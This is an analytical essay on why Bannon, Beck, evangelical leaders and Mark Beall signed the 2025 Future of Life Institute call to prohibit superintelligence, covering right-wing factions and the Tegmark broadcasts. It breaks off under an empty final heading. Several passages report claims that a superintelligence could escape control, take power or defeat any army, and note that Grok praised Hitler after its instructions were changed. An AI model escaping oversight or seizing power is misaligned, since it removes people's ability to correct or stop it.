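# Why Populist and National-Conservative Figures Signed the 2025 Call to Prohibit Superintelligence

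## The two letters and the factions of the American right

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published a 30-word statement calling for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories included AI researchers, clergy, retired officials and actors, as well as well-known figures of the American right such as Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist and now host of *War Room*, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck. In March 2023 the institute had published a milder letter, which asked for a six-month pause in training the largest AI systems. The signatories of that letter were mostly technologists and academics, and included no known figure comparable to Bannon or Beck.

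The institute dates from 2014. Its president is Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, and its executive director is Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Both signed the 2023 letter.

### What each letter asked for

In the first letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the signers asked all AI laboratories to pause immediately, for at least six months, the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that same month. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the six months, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check that developers followed them. The signers said they did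 not want to halt AI development in general, only the race toward ever larger and less predictable models.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signers at the release, the most famous being Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total had reached 27,565 by 5 May, but the laboratories did not pause. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute admitted that people had maliciously added individuals to the early list who had never signed, and said that it had since tightened its checks.

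The second text, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, has no addressee and no time limit. Its signers call for a prohibition until there is both broad scientific consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". They do not say who should enact the prohibition or judge whether these conditions are met. More than 1,300 people had signed when Gizmodo published *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development*, and the count later passed 71,000.

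Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed both letters, denied that the second was a ban or moratorium "in the usual sense" and called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His comment appears in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which the institute's website dates to March 2026, although the statement came out in October 2025. Russell's reading fits the first condition better than the second, because even a superintelligence that every expert thought safe would remain prohibited until the public wanted it.

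A superintelligence would have to outperform every living person in many fields at once, such as mathematics, military planning, law and AI research. A program that only proved theorems better than any mathematician would not qualify. The signers contrast superintelligence with tool AI, which people build for specific tasks and keep under human control, such as a program that marks suspected tumours on a scan and leaves the diagnosis to a doctor. In the press release, Hardin presents such tools for health, energy and education as the alternative to superintelligence, so a signer could still favour a good deal of AI.

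The chatbots on sale in October 2025 were much broader than a tool but well short of superintelligence, so the prohibition would not have applied to them. A signer who objected to one of those chatbots was supporting a ban that would have left it on the market.

The earlier letter was stricter in this respect because it set its limit at the level of an existing model. It also contained lines that could have come from a populist speech. Its signers asked whether we should "automate away all the jobs" and wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

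### Populists, national conservatives, the religious right and the tech right

The populist right sets ordinary working people against economic and political elites, and Bannon is one of its leading voices. The tech right consists of technology investors and executives allied with Trump, such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, who served as Trump's "AI czar". They want fast AI development and light regulation. In the autumn of 2025 City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, described the populist right as stressing heritage and cultural values and the tech right as championing growth and discovery, but acknowledged that both labels are simplified "ideal types". City Journal wants the two groups to stay allied against the left, so it has a reason to treat their quarrel as manageable.

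National conservatism is narrower and more intellectual than populism, with a manifesto and an annual conference. It puts nation, family, religion and tradition before free markets and individual choice. At the first conference, in 2019, the political theorist Yoram Hazony declared independence from neoconservatism, neoliberalism and libertarianism, according to Townhall's *What is National Conservatism?*. The movement's 2022 statement of principles, *National Conservatism*, by Chamberlain, DeMuth and colleagues, holds that public life should be rooted in Christianity wherever Christians are the majority, that the traditional family is the foundation of every other achievement, and that the free market "cannot be absolute". The statement accuses transnational corporations of flooding the country with pornography and addictive substances. But it also calls for a Cold War-style programme of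 public research to keep ahead of China, so the movement was not hostile to technology as such.

The religious right is older and larger than either the populists or the national conservatives. It consists of conservative Christians, mainly evangelicals and Catholics, who enter politics to defend the family, the unborn and the public standing of faith. Many of them are also national conservatives or populists. The three groups overlap so much that Persuasion's *A Taxonomy of the New Right* puts "national conservative populists" in a single class and gives the tech libertarians their own. The three differ mainly in what they would object to first. A populist objects that a few rich men hold the power, whereas a religious conservative may object to what a machine does to the human person even when nobody loses a job.

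The tech right has been both partner and opponent to all three. Its leaders stood behind Trump at his second inauguration in January 2025, and the following month Katherine Boyle, a partner at Andreessen's firm, proposed an alliance of technology and family. By the summer of 2026, the journal The New Atlantis had published *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, which treats the alliance as over and traces the break to rival ideas of what a person is. In its account, social conservatives see a person as a finite body born into a particular family, place and tradition, and want technology to serve that life, while Silicon Valley prizes removing limits. The extreme form of Silicon Valley's view is transhumanism, the belief that humans should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, including by merging with machines.

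The factions also disagree over ordinary policy, including visas for skilled workers and tariffs. Musk called Trump's trade adviser Peter Navarro, a longtime Bannon ally, a "moron", according to New Lines Magazine's *Steve Bannon and Elon Musk Are Battling for the Soul of Trumpism*. Their main dispute over AI has been about preemption, a federal rule that overrides or blocks state laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed barring states from regulating AI for ten years, later cut to five. Mike Davis, an activist lawyer, attacked the plan on Bannon's programme as an "AI amnesty" for monopolists, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. City Journal cites reports that Bannon and Davis were instrumental in its defeat.

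### Four coalitions around the president

In January 2026, Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell, White House correspondent for the conservative Daily Signal, told Bannon on *War Room* that four coalitions were competing for Trump's attention. *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon* (Perrotta, 2026) summarises her account. The accelerationists, led by Andreessen, want the president to speed up AI development. The populists want to protect jobs and rebuild manufacturing. A national security coalition worries about Chinese influence in AI, and a pro-family coalition worries about suicides, chatbots' influence on children, and deepfake pornography. Mitchell described these three groups as united against the accelerationists. Bannon called the contest "by far the most vicious and probably most important fight" he had seen in Washington.

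Mitchell's list is useful because it sorts people by grievance, and three of the grievances recur among the right-wing signers. But her count of three against one favors her host's side, and the national security coalition is a doubtful member of the three. In 2026 The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* named the American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute, two Washington think tanks, as China hawks that are otherwise friendly to AI. They disagree with the accelerationists about selling advanced chips to Chinese customers, but someone can oppose those sales and still want America to build superintelligence first.

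The American Conservative also identified a group that Mitchell left out, a large pro-business middle between the techno-optimists and the sceptics, who come mostly from the religious and populist corners of the right. This middle includes "the overwhelming majority of elected Republicans". It has no strong convictions about AI and more often than not sides with the optimists, who are the smallest of the three camps but hold the commanding positions in the administration. If that is right, the populists need to persuade Republicans who have hardly thought about AI more than they need to beat Andreessen. In the autumn of 2026, *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) reported that frontier technology was still dividing the right.

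### The conference of September 2025

Seven weeks before the statement, the factions met in Washington at the fifth National Conservatism Conference, or NatCon. When speakers at earlier conferences talked about technology, they discussed censorship, economic concentration and the effect on American culture, according to The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025). This time they talked about AI itself. Rachel Bovard, who opened the conference, said "there is no such thing as a transhuman conservatism". Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, said "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist". In his closing remarks, Bannon granted that AI might have tremendous benefits but compared its dangers to a bottomless pit.

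In the sharpest exchange, Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, told Shyam Sankar from the audience that the AI industry had almost nothing in common with national conservatism. Sankar is chief technology officer of the data company Palantir. Miller had already called AI developers "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation" in a talk of his own. *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* (2025), a press report that the Institute for Family Studies reposted in part, opens with the scene. (MAGA, for "Make America Great Again", is the name of Trump's movement.) The forum post *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI* quotes the report at greater length, including its description of deep suspicion of the technology industry among nearly all the speakers, though some accepted that society could gain from AI. A commenter under the post objected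 that Miller already belonged to the AI safety community and so was not representative of MAGA opinion. This is a fair warning against treating Miller's views as typical, but it does not apply to Hawley or Bovard.

Meanwhile the administration was courting the companies. On 4 September, the day Hawley spoke, Trump hosted two dozen technology leaders for dinner at the White House. He sat beside Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and Sam Altman of OpenAI thanked him for being "such a pro-business, pro-innovation president". The divide was a little less clear than WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI* suggested when it presented Hawley's speech and the dinner as proof of a chasm in the coalition. Dean Ball, lead author of the administration's AI Action Plan, also spoke at NatCon, where he warned that "a tiny error" could send the country down a deeply wrong path. On the day of the dinner, Melania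 Trump told a White House meeting on AI in education that parents and leaders must manage AI's growth responsibly.

### Beck, Musk and Vance

The labels fit some people badly, including Beck. He is a broadcaster whose politics start from the Constitution and the American founders, and some conservatives in that tradition disagree with national conservatism. The scholar Charles Kesler refused to sign the 2022 statement of principles by Chamberlain and colleagues, and argued instead for a distinctively American conservatism built on the constitutionalism of the Revolution. Hazony replied in *National Conservatism and Its Discontents* that he remained unconvinced. The signatories that The American Conservative printed under the statement include the technology investor Peter Thiel, but neither Beck nor Bannon. "Constitutional conservative" describes Beck more accurately than "national-conservative",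 which better describes a set of ideas circulating around the superintelligence statement.

Musk also fits the scheme poorly. He signed the pause letter in 2023, before his alliance with Trump, so counting him as a right-wing signer would project his later politics onto it. He went on to lead the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting project, fell out with the president in 2025 and then, according to Chronicles' *MAGA's Transhumanist Tension* (2025), seemingly reconciled with him. He did not sign the 2025 statement, though Gizmodo noted that the institute's website quotes him, along with Altman, Sacks and other industry figures who had not signed. Musk therefore signed only the first letter and Bannon only the second, and the worry about AI that Musk endorsed in 2023 did not keep him out of the tech right.

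Vice President JD Vance claims to belong to both the populist and the technologist camps. In Paris in February 2025, he warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the AI industry (Adamson and Madhani, 2025). A month later, he told an audience of technology founders and investors that he was "a proud member of both tribes". In *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit*, Vance (2025) argued that both groups have reason to oppose globalisation, because cheap labour had taken workers' jobs and let companies avoid innovating. The political scientist Henry Farrell was not persuaded, and argued in *The Reactionary Right is Not a Monolith* that when a politician repeatedly denies that a tension matters, the denials are excellent evidence that it does.

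Vance said that summer that he "could kinda go both ways" on preemption. He reasoned that it would stop California from imposing progressive rules on AI, but would also stop Tennessee from protecting its country musicians. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, called his later manner a "half-skeptical act" and a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trumpism. Whether or not it is an act, Vance talks about work and purpose as the populists do while serving in an administration that has mostly given the technology companies what they asked for.

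## Who signed from the right, and the reasons they gave

### The signers

At least five people on or near the American right signed the superintelligence statement: Bannon, Beck, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official. Hardin named all five in the press release. The institute gave Bannon and Beck the most prominent places. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, lists them sixth and seventh on the statement's front page, behind three computer scientists and the businessmen Steve Wozniak and Richard Branson, and just ahead of Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now* describes Bannon and Beck's presence as an attempt by the organisers to appeal to Trump's MAGA movement, which may explain why the institute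 wanted them but not why they agreed to sign.

Bannon was executive chairman of Breitbart News, a right-wing news site, before he became Trump's strategist. Beck founded Blaze Media and hosts a radio programme. The press release includes short comments from the other three, but none from Bannon or Beck.

Moore heads the Congress of Christian Leaders. He was one of Trump's earliest supporters and advisers, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The article discloses that the Future of Life Institute funds Transformer's publisher. Moore wanted the country to "rapidly develop powerful AI tools" that cure diseases and solve practical problems, but he called superintelligent machines dangerous, immoral and "completely unnecessary". His comment goes further than the text he signed, which would let development resume once scientists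 and the public were satisfied. Better engineering might remove the danger, but it would not make an immoral or pointless machine acceptable.

Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, was milder. He objected to a race "without clear and morally informed parameters" and hoped people would "harness this amazing technology" to relieve suffering. He named no company or elite. His comment is compatible with building superintelligence one day, under moral limits he did not specify.

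Beall is the hardest of the five to place. He was director of AI strategy and policy at the Department of Defense, and he signed the 2023 statement in which the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, asked governments to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. He therefore came to the subject through defence, before the populist revolt of 2025. In testimony to a House committee on China in June 2025, Beall (2025) asked for "deregulation and acceleration" and wanted soldiers and spies to get new AI systems in days instead of months or years. But in the same testimony he called superintelligence a possible existential crisis, and in October he wrote that without safeguards it could be the ultimate expression of human hubris, "power without moral restraint".

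Of the five, only Bannon is plainly a populist. Moore and Kim are religious conservatives, Beck is a constitutional conservative, and Beall is a defence specialist who favours rapid development of all AI short of superintelligence. None of them is a leading theorist of national conservatism, although Bannon spoke at the movement's conference. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama, also signed, but his service under a Republican president is weak evidence that he is on the right.

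### Politicians, Allen and Steinhauser

No serving Republican politician appears among the signers whom the Future of Life Institute publicised. Its newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, counts seven former members of Congress from both parties. thezvi lists a serving Democratic congressman, Don Beyer of Virginia, among the signers who commented. Beyer said developers and policymakers "must consider the potential danger" that the signers had raised, which is much weaker than calling for a prohibition.

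A Republican state legislator may have signed unnoticed among the tens of thousands of signatories, 5,000 of whom came from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. But the institute was courting the right and would hardly have kept quiet about a Republican senator. Neither its press release nor its newsletter mentions Hawley, who had denounced transhumanism in September. Republicans in office had a reason to hold back, because a congressman who needs the White House's help risks more by contradicting it than a broadcaster does. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, had recently dismissed the existential risk of AI, and Sacks had accused the AI company Anthropic of "fear-mongering" the week before, as Transformer noted.

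Joe Allen and Brendan Steinhauser are often mentioned alongside Bannon in this dispute, but neither the press release nor the October 2025 news coverage names either man as a signer. They may still have signed, since most of the signers were not famous enough to mention. Smith describes Allen as the former "transhumanism editor" of *War Room*, and Allen took part in the broadcast with Tegmark on the day the statement came out. Steinhauser runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group.

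In March 2026, Allen and Steinhauser both endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), Allen for a group called Humans First and Steinhauser for his alliance. One clause repeats the October call's demand almost word for word, so both men had publicly backed the prohibition within five months, whether or not they signed the original. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Steinhauser and Bannon signed a letter in May urging Trump to vet AI models before their release.

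### The two broadcasts

Bannon and Beck did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. In *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban*, Reuters reporter Dastin (2025) inferred from their support that unease about AI may be growing on the populist right. The best evidence of the two men's own reasons is what they broadcast the same day, when Tegmark appeared on both their programmes.

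Quotations from the transcripts need care because both contain errors. Glenn Beck's website labels the text of *Is Silicon Valley creating our cyborg replacements?!* a rush transcript that may contain errors. When Beck asks what such different signers have in common, Tegmark answers in the transcript that "they aren't human", but he almost certainly said that they were. The automatic transcript of *War Room* is worse, because it swaps the speakers. Most of the words attributed to Allen, Bannon's technology editor, are those of Tegmark, from the Future of Life Institute, and the words attributed to Tegmark appear to be Allen's.

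Even a perfect transcript would leave Beck's own reasons partly uncertain. Tegmark made most of the argument on Beck's programme, and Beck often answered "Right" or "Agreed", which does not necessarily mean he accepted every step. The passages before the break and at the end, where Beck made the case in his own words, are therefore better evidence of what moved him than the longer stretches in which he listened.

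The two programmes share an argument with four premises:

1. AI companies intend to build a machine that nobody can control.
2. Such a machine would be a master and not a tool.
3. The public never agreed to it.
4. Governments can stop it, as they stopped human cloning.

People with little else in common can accept that the development of superintelligence should stop. Beck told his listeners that he disagreed with some of the other signers on almost everything. According to thezvi, Nate Soares, a veteran of AI safety research, would have written a different statement but signed this one anyway.

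### Master or tool

The first premise contains two claims, and the one about intentions is easy to support. Meta has a division devoted to superintelligence, which Zuckerberg has said is "in sight", as Gizmodo reported. The claim about control is harder to support, and some signers stated it more strongly than others. According to the introduction to Beck's interview, Tegmark warns that superintelligence "cannot be controlled" and will take power if anyone creates it. Moore wrote only that "nobody knows how to control" such machines. A ban ought to be permanent if control is impossible, but if the problem is merely unsolved, it ought to last only until someone solves it. The signed text relies only on the weaker claim, and its condition about scientific consensus would make little sense if the stronger one were true.

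A listener who distrusts scientists can still accept this premise, because some of the warnings come from the industry. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", a line Gizmodo quotes. Beall told Congress that the architects of these systems were buying remote bunkers. Such remarks show that developers have taken the danger seriously, or wanted to appear to, but not that the danger is unmanageable. Altman evidently thought it was manageable, since he helped found OpenAI later that year.

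The second premise is Beck's own. While explaining why such a diverse group had signed, he told his audience, "This is the end of humanity, if we lose control of our technology," and then, "It will become a master and not a tool." This is the plainest statement of his reasons in the broadcast.

Beck's contrast between a tool and a master depends on who decides what the machine does. A crane is far stronger than its operator but remains a tool because it lifts what he wants lifted. A superintelligence that reliably obeyed its owner would also be a tool, but only the owner's. Everyone else might then have a human master, which is closer to what Bannon fears when he attacks "oligarchs". Beck's objection therefore assumes that people could not control a superintelligence. If engineers learned to control it, he would have to object to the people who owned it instead.

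### Consent and Altman's essay

Tegmark asked Beck who had consulted the average listener about merging with machines, and Beck answered, "Nobody." Tegmark had been playing with his two-year-old son that morning, and he called it "completely nuts" that someone might force the boy to merge with a machine without his parents having any say. He said that a few men in San Francisco who had drunk too much Red Bull should not make such decisions for the rest of us, and Beck added, "For all of humanity."

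This combines two complaints about consent. One is about fusing a child with a machine by force, which almost everyone would oppose, but Tegmark cited no company that proposed to do so. The broader complaint, and the one relevant to the statement, is that a handful of firms should not be free to create superintelligence without public approval if everyone will live with the consequences. The statement includes this as the condition of "strong public buy-in". Aguirre said in the press release that nobody developing these systems had been "asking humanity if this is OK", and Tegmark told Beck's audience about a new poll in which fewer than one in twenty Americans wanted the race.

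One objection is that the public never voted on the car, the television or the internet either. Inventors do not normally ask permission, and a conservative who values free enterprise has reason to be glad of it. Beck did not address this objection, but he could answer it from his own premises. A family can refuse to own a television, and a country can later restrict a technology it regrets, but nobody could opt out of a superintelligence that had escaped human control or repeal it. This is a good answer if the danger is real. The argument from consent is therefore much weaker without the argument about control, and a listener who thinks superintelligence will be an ordinary product has less reason to demand a vote on it.

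Tegmark read from *The Merge*, a 2017 essay by Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, to show that Silicon Valley wanted to merge people with machines. He said Altman wrote it before his media team told him to tone down his language. In the essay, Altman wrote that "we will be the first species ever to design our own descendants" and guessed at two outcomes. Humans could be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence", like the small program that starts a computer and hands over to a bigger one, and then fade into a side branch of evolution. Or they could work out "what a successful merge looks like". Tegmark quoted this passage closely, as far as the garbled transcript shows. He was also right that Altman preferred a merge. Altman called it "probably our best-case scenario", because two species that both wanted to dominate the planet would come into conflict, and he would rather have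 everyone on one team.

But Tegmark left out much of Altman's essay. Altman thought the merge had already begun, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. He wrote that it might mean electrodes in the brain, or "we could all just become really close friends with a chatbot". He did not propose forcing anyone to merge, and he ended by asking the world to take the subject more seriously, because global coordination is slow and "we need it for this". The essay reads more like a forecast than the plan that the broadcast suggested. Altman seems to expect superhuman AI whatever anyone does and to be looking for the least bad way to live with it.

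That does not answer the complaint about consent. Altman was already working on OpenAI when he wrote the essay, so he was helping to bring about what he predicted. He asked for coordination but did not suggest that the public might use it to say no.

Beck and his company overstated the evidence more than Tegmark did. Blaze Media's *Max Tegmark tells Glenn Beck how we halt the AI overlords* (2025) presents Altman as determined to see superintelligence happen "at any cost", but Altman does not express that resolve in the essay. Beck also said Altman believes he is creating God, which Altman does not write there either.

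The Debrief connects Altman's 2017 essay with Merge Labs, his later brain-interface venture, which makes the literal reading of "merge" harder to dismiss. But in 2026 he wrote that his company wanted to build tools that "augment and elevate people" and "not entities to replace them", the same distinction the signers had used against him. The Nation (2026) took this as an attempt to reassure people after a wave of layoffs and contrasted it with the 2017 essay.

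### Could anyone stop it?

Tegmark told Beck that the companies' lobbyists want people to think superintelligence is unstoppable. He compared them to an invading power that tells the other side not to bother fighting. Altman's essay does support him on this point. Altman wrote that the merge "probably cannot be stopped" because scientific advances eventually happen unless the laws of physics prevent them.

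Tegmark offered human cloning as a counterexample. He said a company could make a great deal of money by cloning talented people and selling their services, yet nobody does it. Scientists and the public debated cloning in the 1970s, he said, and feared losing control of the species, so it became too stigmatized to happen. Beck then recalled that somebody in China had done it anyway, and Tegmark took this as support for his point because the Chinese government had jailed the man. They were probably thinking of He Jiankui, who had not cloned anyone but went to prison in 2019 for editing the genes of human embryos. His case still supports Tegmark's argument in part, since China punished a scientist for altering human beings without permission, but the stigma did not deter him and the punishment came after the babies were born.

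The taboo on human cloning does refute the claim that every possible and profitable technology must be developed, but it gives less reason to expect that superintelligence can be stopped in the same way. The birth of a cloned child is a definite event that doctors would recognise, whereas AI systems become more capable gradually, and the same computers and researchers that produce a useful medical program can also produce its more dangerous successor. Cloning also had no large industry behind it when the taboo formed, while some of the world's richest companies have already invested heavily in the effort to build superintelligence.

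Tegmark told CBS News that it was important to stigmatise the race anyway, "to the point where the U.S. government just steps in". This aim explains why a 30-word statement with no enforcement clause seemed worth signing. The institute wrote in the preamble that the statement was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose the race, and Tegmark told Beck that many people keep quiet for fear of sounding like Luddites. If the statement works this way, Bannon and Beck were valuable because their audiences would not have listened to a computer scientist from Berkeley.

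Beck also asked whether anyone could catch people with laboratories and computing time "before they go down that road". Tegmark said it was possible and gave the example of drug regulation. He said drug companies once sold whatever they liked, until thalidomide, a sedative that doctors gave to pregnant women, caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs, and the outrage led to safety standards. His account is wrong, since the usual estimate is about 10,000 affected children worldwide, with very few in the United States because an American regulator had refused to approve the drug. The true history would have supported his argument better because it shows a government agency preventing a disaster by demanding proof of safety first.

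Tegmark added that a restaurant across the street from an AI company must satisfy a health inspector before it sells its first sandwich, and that exempting AI companies from safety standards would be "corporate welfare". The phrase suits a conservative audience because it presents regulation as removing a privilege. But health inspectors know where the restaurants are, and Beck had asked how anyone would find a hidden laboratory. Tegmark did not explain how.

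### "China is rushing towards it"

Beck himself raised the most common objection to any American ban, which is that China is also rushing towards superintelligence. If the United States stops and China does not, Americans may end up living under a Chinese superintelligence, which populists and religious conservatives would not consider an improvement.

Tegmark replied that the United States and China are in two races. The first is for economic, military and technological dominance, which they pursue by building tools they can control. The second is to be first with a superintelligence that neither could control. He called the second a "suicide race" because the winner would lose power along with everyone else. He compared the situation to the Cold War, in which America won the contest for dominance while both sides declined to start a nuclear war. They did not need to trust each other, he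 said, because each side knew that such a war was suicide and knew that the other knew it. Beck agreed, saying that Chinese leaders are "control freaks" and so would not want to hand control of their country to a machine.

Beall had used the same formula four months earlier, when he told the House committee, "We're not in one AI race with China – we're in two." In a talk, *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, he called Tegmark his friend and argued that no army could defeat a superintelligence once it had escaped, so the argument evidently circulated among people who knew one another. It suits conservatives well because a signer can want to beat China in weapons, industry and medicine and still refuse to build a superintelligence, which would make the victory worthless.

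The nuclear comparison has a weakness, however. The superpowers refrained from using their nuclear weapons against each other, but they built tens of thousands of them. On Tegmark's account, the fatal step with superintelligence is building it, so the Cold War is a precedent for the wrong kind of restraint. Deterrence also worked because both governments believed in the danger. A Chinese leader who thought his engineers could keep a superintelligence obedient would see it as a prize rather than as suicide, and so would an American president. The two races also use many of the same chips, researchers and methods, so a country that moved as fast as it could in one could get far in the other without having decided to enter it.

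Beall was more cautious than Tegmark about trust. He told the committee that America might need a treaty and should be open to "a narrow bilateral dialogue" on superintelligence. With proper verification, he said, "maybe there could be a deal".

Bannon answered the objection differently on *War Room*, saying he wanted to cut China off from American money and technology. His answer depends on limiting what Chinese leaders can buy, so it doesn't rely on their beliefs, as Tegmark's does, or require trusting the Chinese Communist Party to be prudent. It also fits Bannon's politics much better, since he can oppose both the American laboratories and the Chinese government, and can blame American investors and exporters for helping Beijing compete.

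If China can eventually make its own advanced chips, a blockade only delays it, and the delay is useful only if somebody uses it to reach an agreement or to learn how to control the machines. A blockade also does nothing to stop an American company from building a superintelligence first, so Bannon still needs the prohibition at home. Bannon's and Tegmark's replies are compatible, and Beall combined them in his testimony. He complained that Chinese military researchers "freely buy, steal, download, and then weaponize American technology", and he proposed to protect American technology, spread it quickly among allies, and prepare for a bargain on superintelligence.

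### Beck's own AI

Beck uses AI himself. In a December 2025 segment, printed below the Tegmark interview on his website, he announced "our first offering from Glenn AI", available to listeners the next day. It was apparently a Christmas song, since he introduced it by recalling a holiday parody from years before.

Beck's use of AI to help make a song is consistent with his signature. The program he used is far from superintelligence, and he had told his audience in October that they need not fear AI as long as they treated it as a tool and remained "the master". He opposed superintelligence while continuing to use other kinds of AI, as Moore and Kim hoped people would.

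But in his closing remarks to Tegmark's interview he gave the word "master" a second meaning. He warned that too many people will let AI make their decisions until their "brain is going to go soft", and that if it then becomes superintelligent, "you're a slave to it". The first danger doesn't require a powerful machine. People can enslave themselves to an ordinary chatbot by relying on it too much, and the defence is self-discipline. The prohibition deals only with the second danger, a machine stronger than everyone, against which self-discipline would not help. Glenn AI involves the first danger, because whether it counts as a tool depends on its users' habits.

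Altman had worried about the same thing. In a footnote to *The Merge*, he called the hacking of people's attention "the sugar epidemic of this generation" and regretted the loss of his own attention span. He and Beck agreed that people were already surrendering their judgement to machines. Beck concluded that "it has to stop", but Altman thought that the process could not be stopped and that humans should look for a good way to complete it.

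The distinction between tool and master is also harder to apply in business than to state. Many AI products run on general models rented from the large laboratories. If Glenn AI is one of them, Beck's customers help pay for the research he wants the government to prohibit. A signer could reply that people who buy aspirin are not responsible for everything a drug company does, and that the prohibition would still let the companies sell useful tools. That reply works only if a regulator can tell when a general model has stopped being a tool, and neither Beck nor Tegmark offered a test for that on the air.

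## Distrust of the technology companies

Bannon worries about the men who might control AI at least as much as he worries that nobody could control it, which was Beck's main concern. In July 2025, Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* quoted him as saying that he was not against AI but against "a completely unregulated AI driven by four people". He meant Altman, Musk, Sacks and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and he later added Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

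The argument behind this remark is that a few technology companies already hold great political and cultural power and have used it against conservatives. On this view, superintelligence would make their power irreversible, so the country must not let them build it. The argument does not depend on AI escaping human control, so someone who thinks a robot takeover is science fiction can accept it.

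### Techno-feudalism

Three days before Trump's second inauguration, Bannon complained on air about the billionaires who would sit behind the president. When Inskeep (2025) of NPR asked him to explain in *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win*, Bannon described two sets of oligarchs, one on Wall Street and one in Silicon Valley. He said that those in Silicon Valley "don't believe in the underlying tenets of self-governance" and called their outlook techno-feudalism.

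The word "technofeudalism" was already current on the left. The economist Yanis Varoufakis made it the title of a 2023 book arguing that the owners of online platforms collect rent from everyone who trades there, much as lords once did from the people who worked their land. Bannon uses it more loosely. With Inskeep he meant a belief about government, but soon afterwards he told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that feudalism was also the oligarchs' business model, according to Raw Story's *'Disgusting and revolting': Bannon scorches billionaire MAGA devotees in NYT interview*. The two meanings are related, since a tenant who depends on his lord for a living cannot easily govern himself. Bannon's other favourite term, "broligarch", blends "bro" and "oligarch" and refers to the same people.

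The companies' political spending is the easiest evidence to check. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a $100 million super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited sums) that opposes strict AI safeguards, according to The Daily Signal's *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*. SAN's *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat* cites a Politico report that the group spent roughly $8 million trying to defeat Alex Bores, an AI safety advocate, in a New York congressional primary.

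Bannon has been inconsistent about how powerful the technology billionaires are. He told Inskeep that Musk had "very little power" with Trump, and that the billionaires were at the inauguration because Trump's movement had broken them. Later in 2025 he told the New York Times that they were "inside the wire". He also praised Musk to Inskeep for bringing the European right "unlimited cash" and a social media platform that he could open or close to people. When he attacks Silicon Valley, Bannon calls this combination of money and control over speech feudal, so his objection seems to depend partly on whom the power serves.

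### Deleted accounts and biased chatbots

The conservative grievance against the platforms predates chatbots. AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) traces it to the belief that social media companies stifled speech during the COVID-19 pandemic and around elections. The most famous case came after Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Twitter banned Trump permanently, Facebook and YouTube suspended him, and Twitter removed more than 70,000 accounts that had spread the QAnon conspiracy theory. YouTube also deleted the channel on which Bannon streamed *War Room*. Twitter had banned the programme's account two months earlier, after Bannon talked about putting two officials' heads on pikes.

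The companies said they were trying to prevent more violence, and removing a threat is different from punishing an opinion. The populists have a better case over Parler, a social network popular with conservatives. Apple and Google dropped it from their app stores and Amazon stopped hosting it, taking the whole network offline within days without a court order.

The companies have since reversed much of this. Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and restored Trump's account, Meta restored his accounts in 2023, and Zuckerberg announced the end of Meta's American fact-checking programme in January 2025. A defender of the companies could fairly say that the complaint is out of date. A populist could reply that if one owner can change the rules for hundreds of millions of people, the next can change them back. This is a good reply, but it shifts the complaint from bias against conservatives to owners'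 unchecked power, and a liberal who dislikes how Musk runs Twitter could make the same complaint.

The evidence about chatbots is similarly mixed. In February 2024 Google's Gemini generated images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers, and Google apologised and suspended the tool's ability to generate images of people. Researchers who give chatbots political questionnaires have usually found the answers somewhat left of centre, although the results vary with the wording. But in July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler after xAI had rewritten its instructions to make it less politically correct. Companies can evidently push a chatbot in either political direction, though not always with the result they intended. Slanted answers are also harder to notice than deleted posts or a ban like Trump's from Twitter, because someone who asks a chatbot about immigration does not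 see what another company's chatbot would have said.

### Why the power would be permanent

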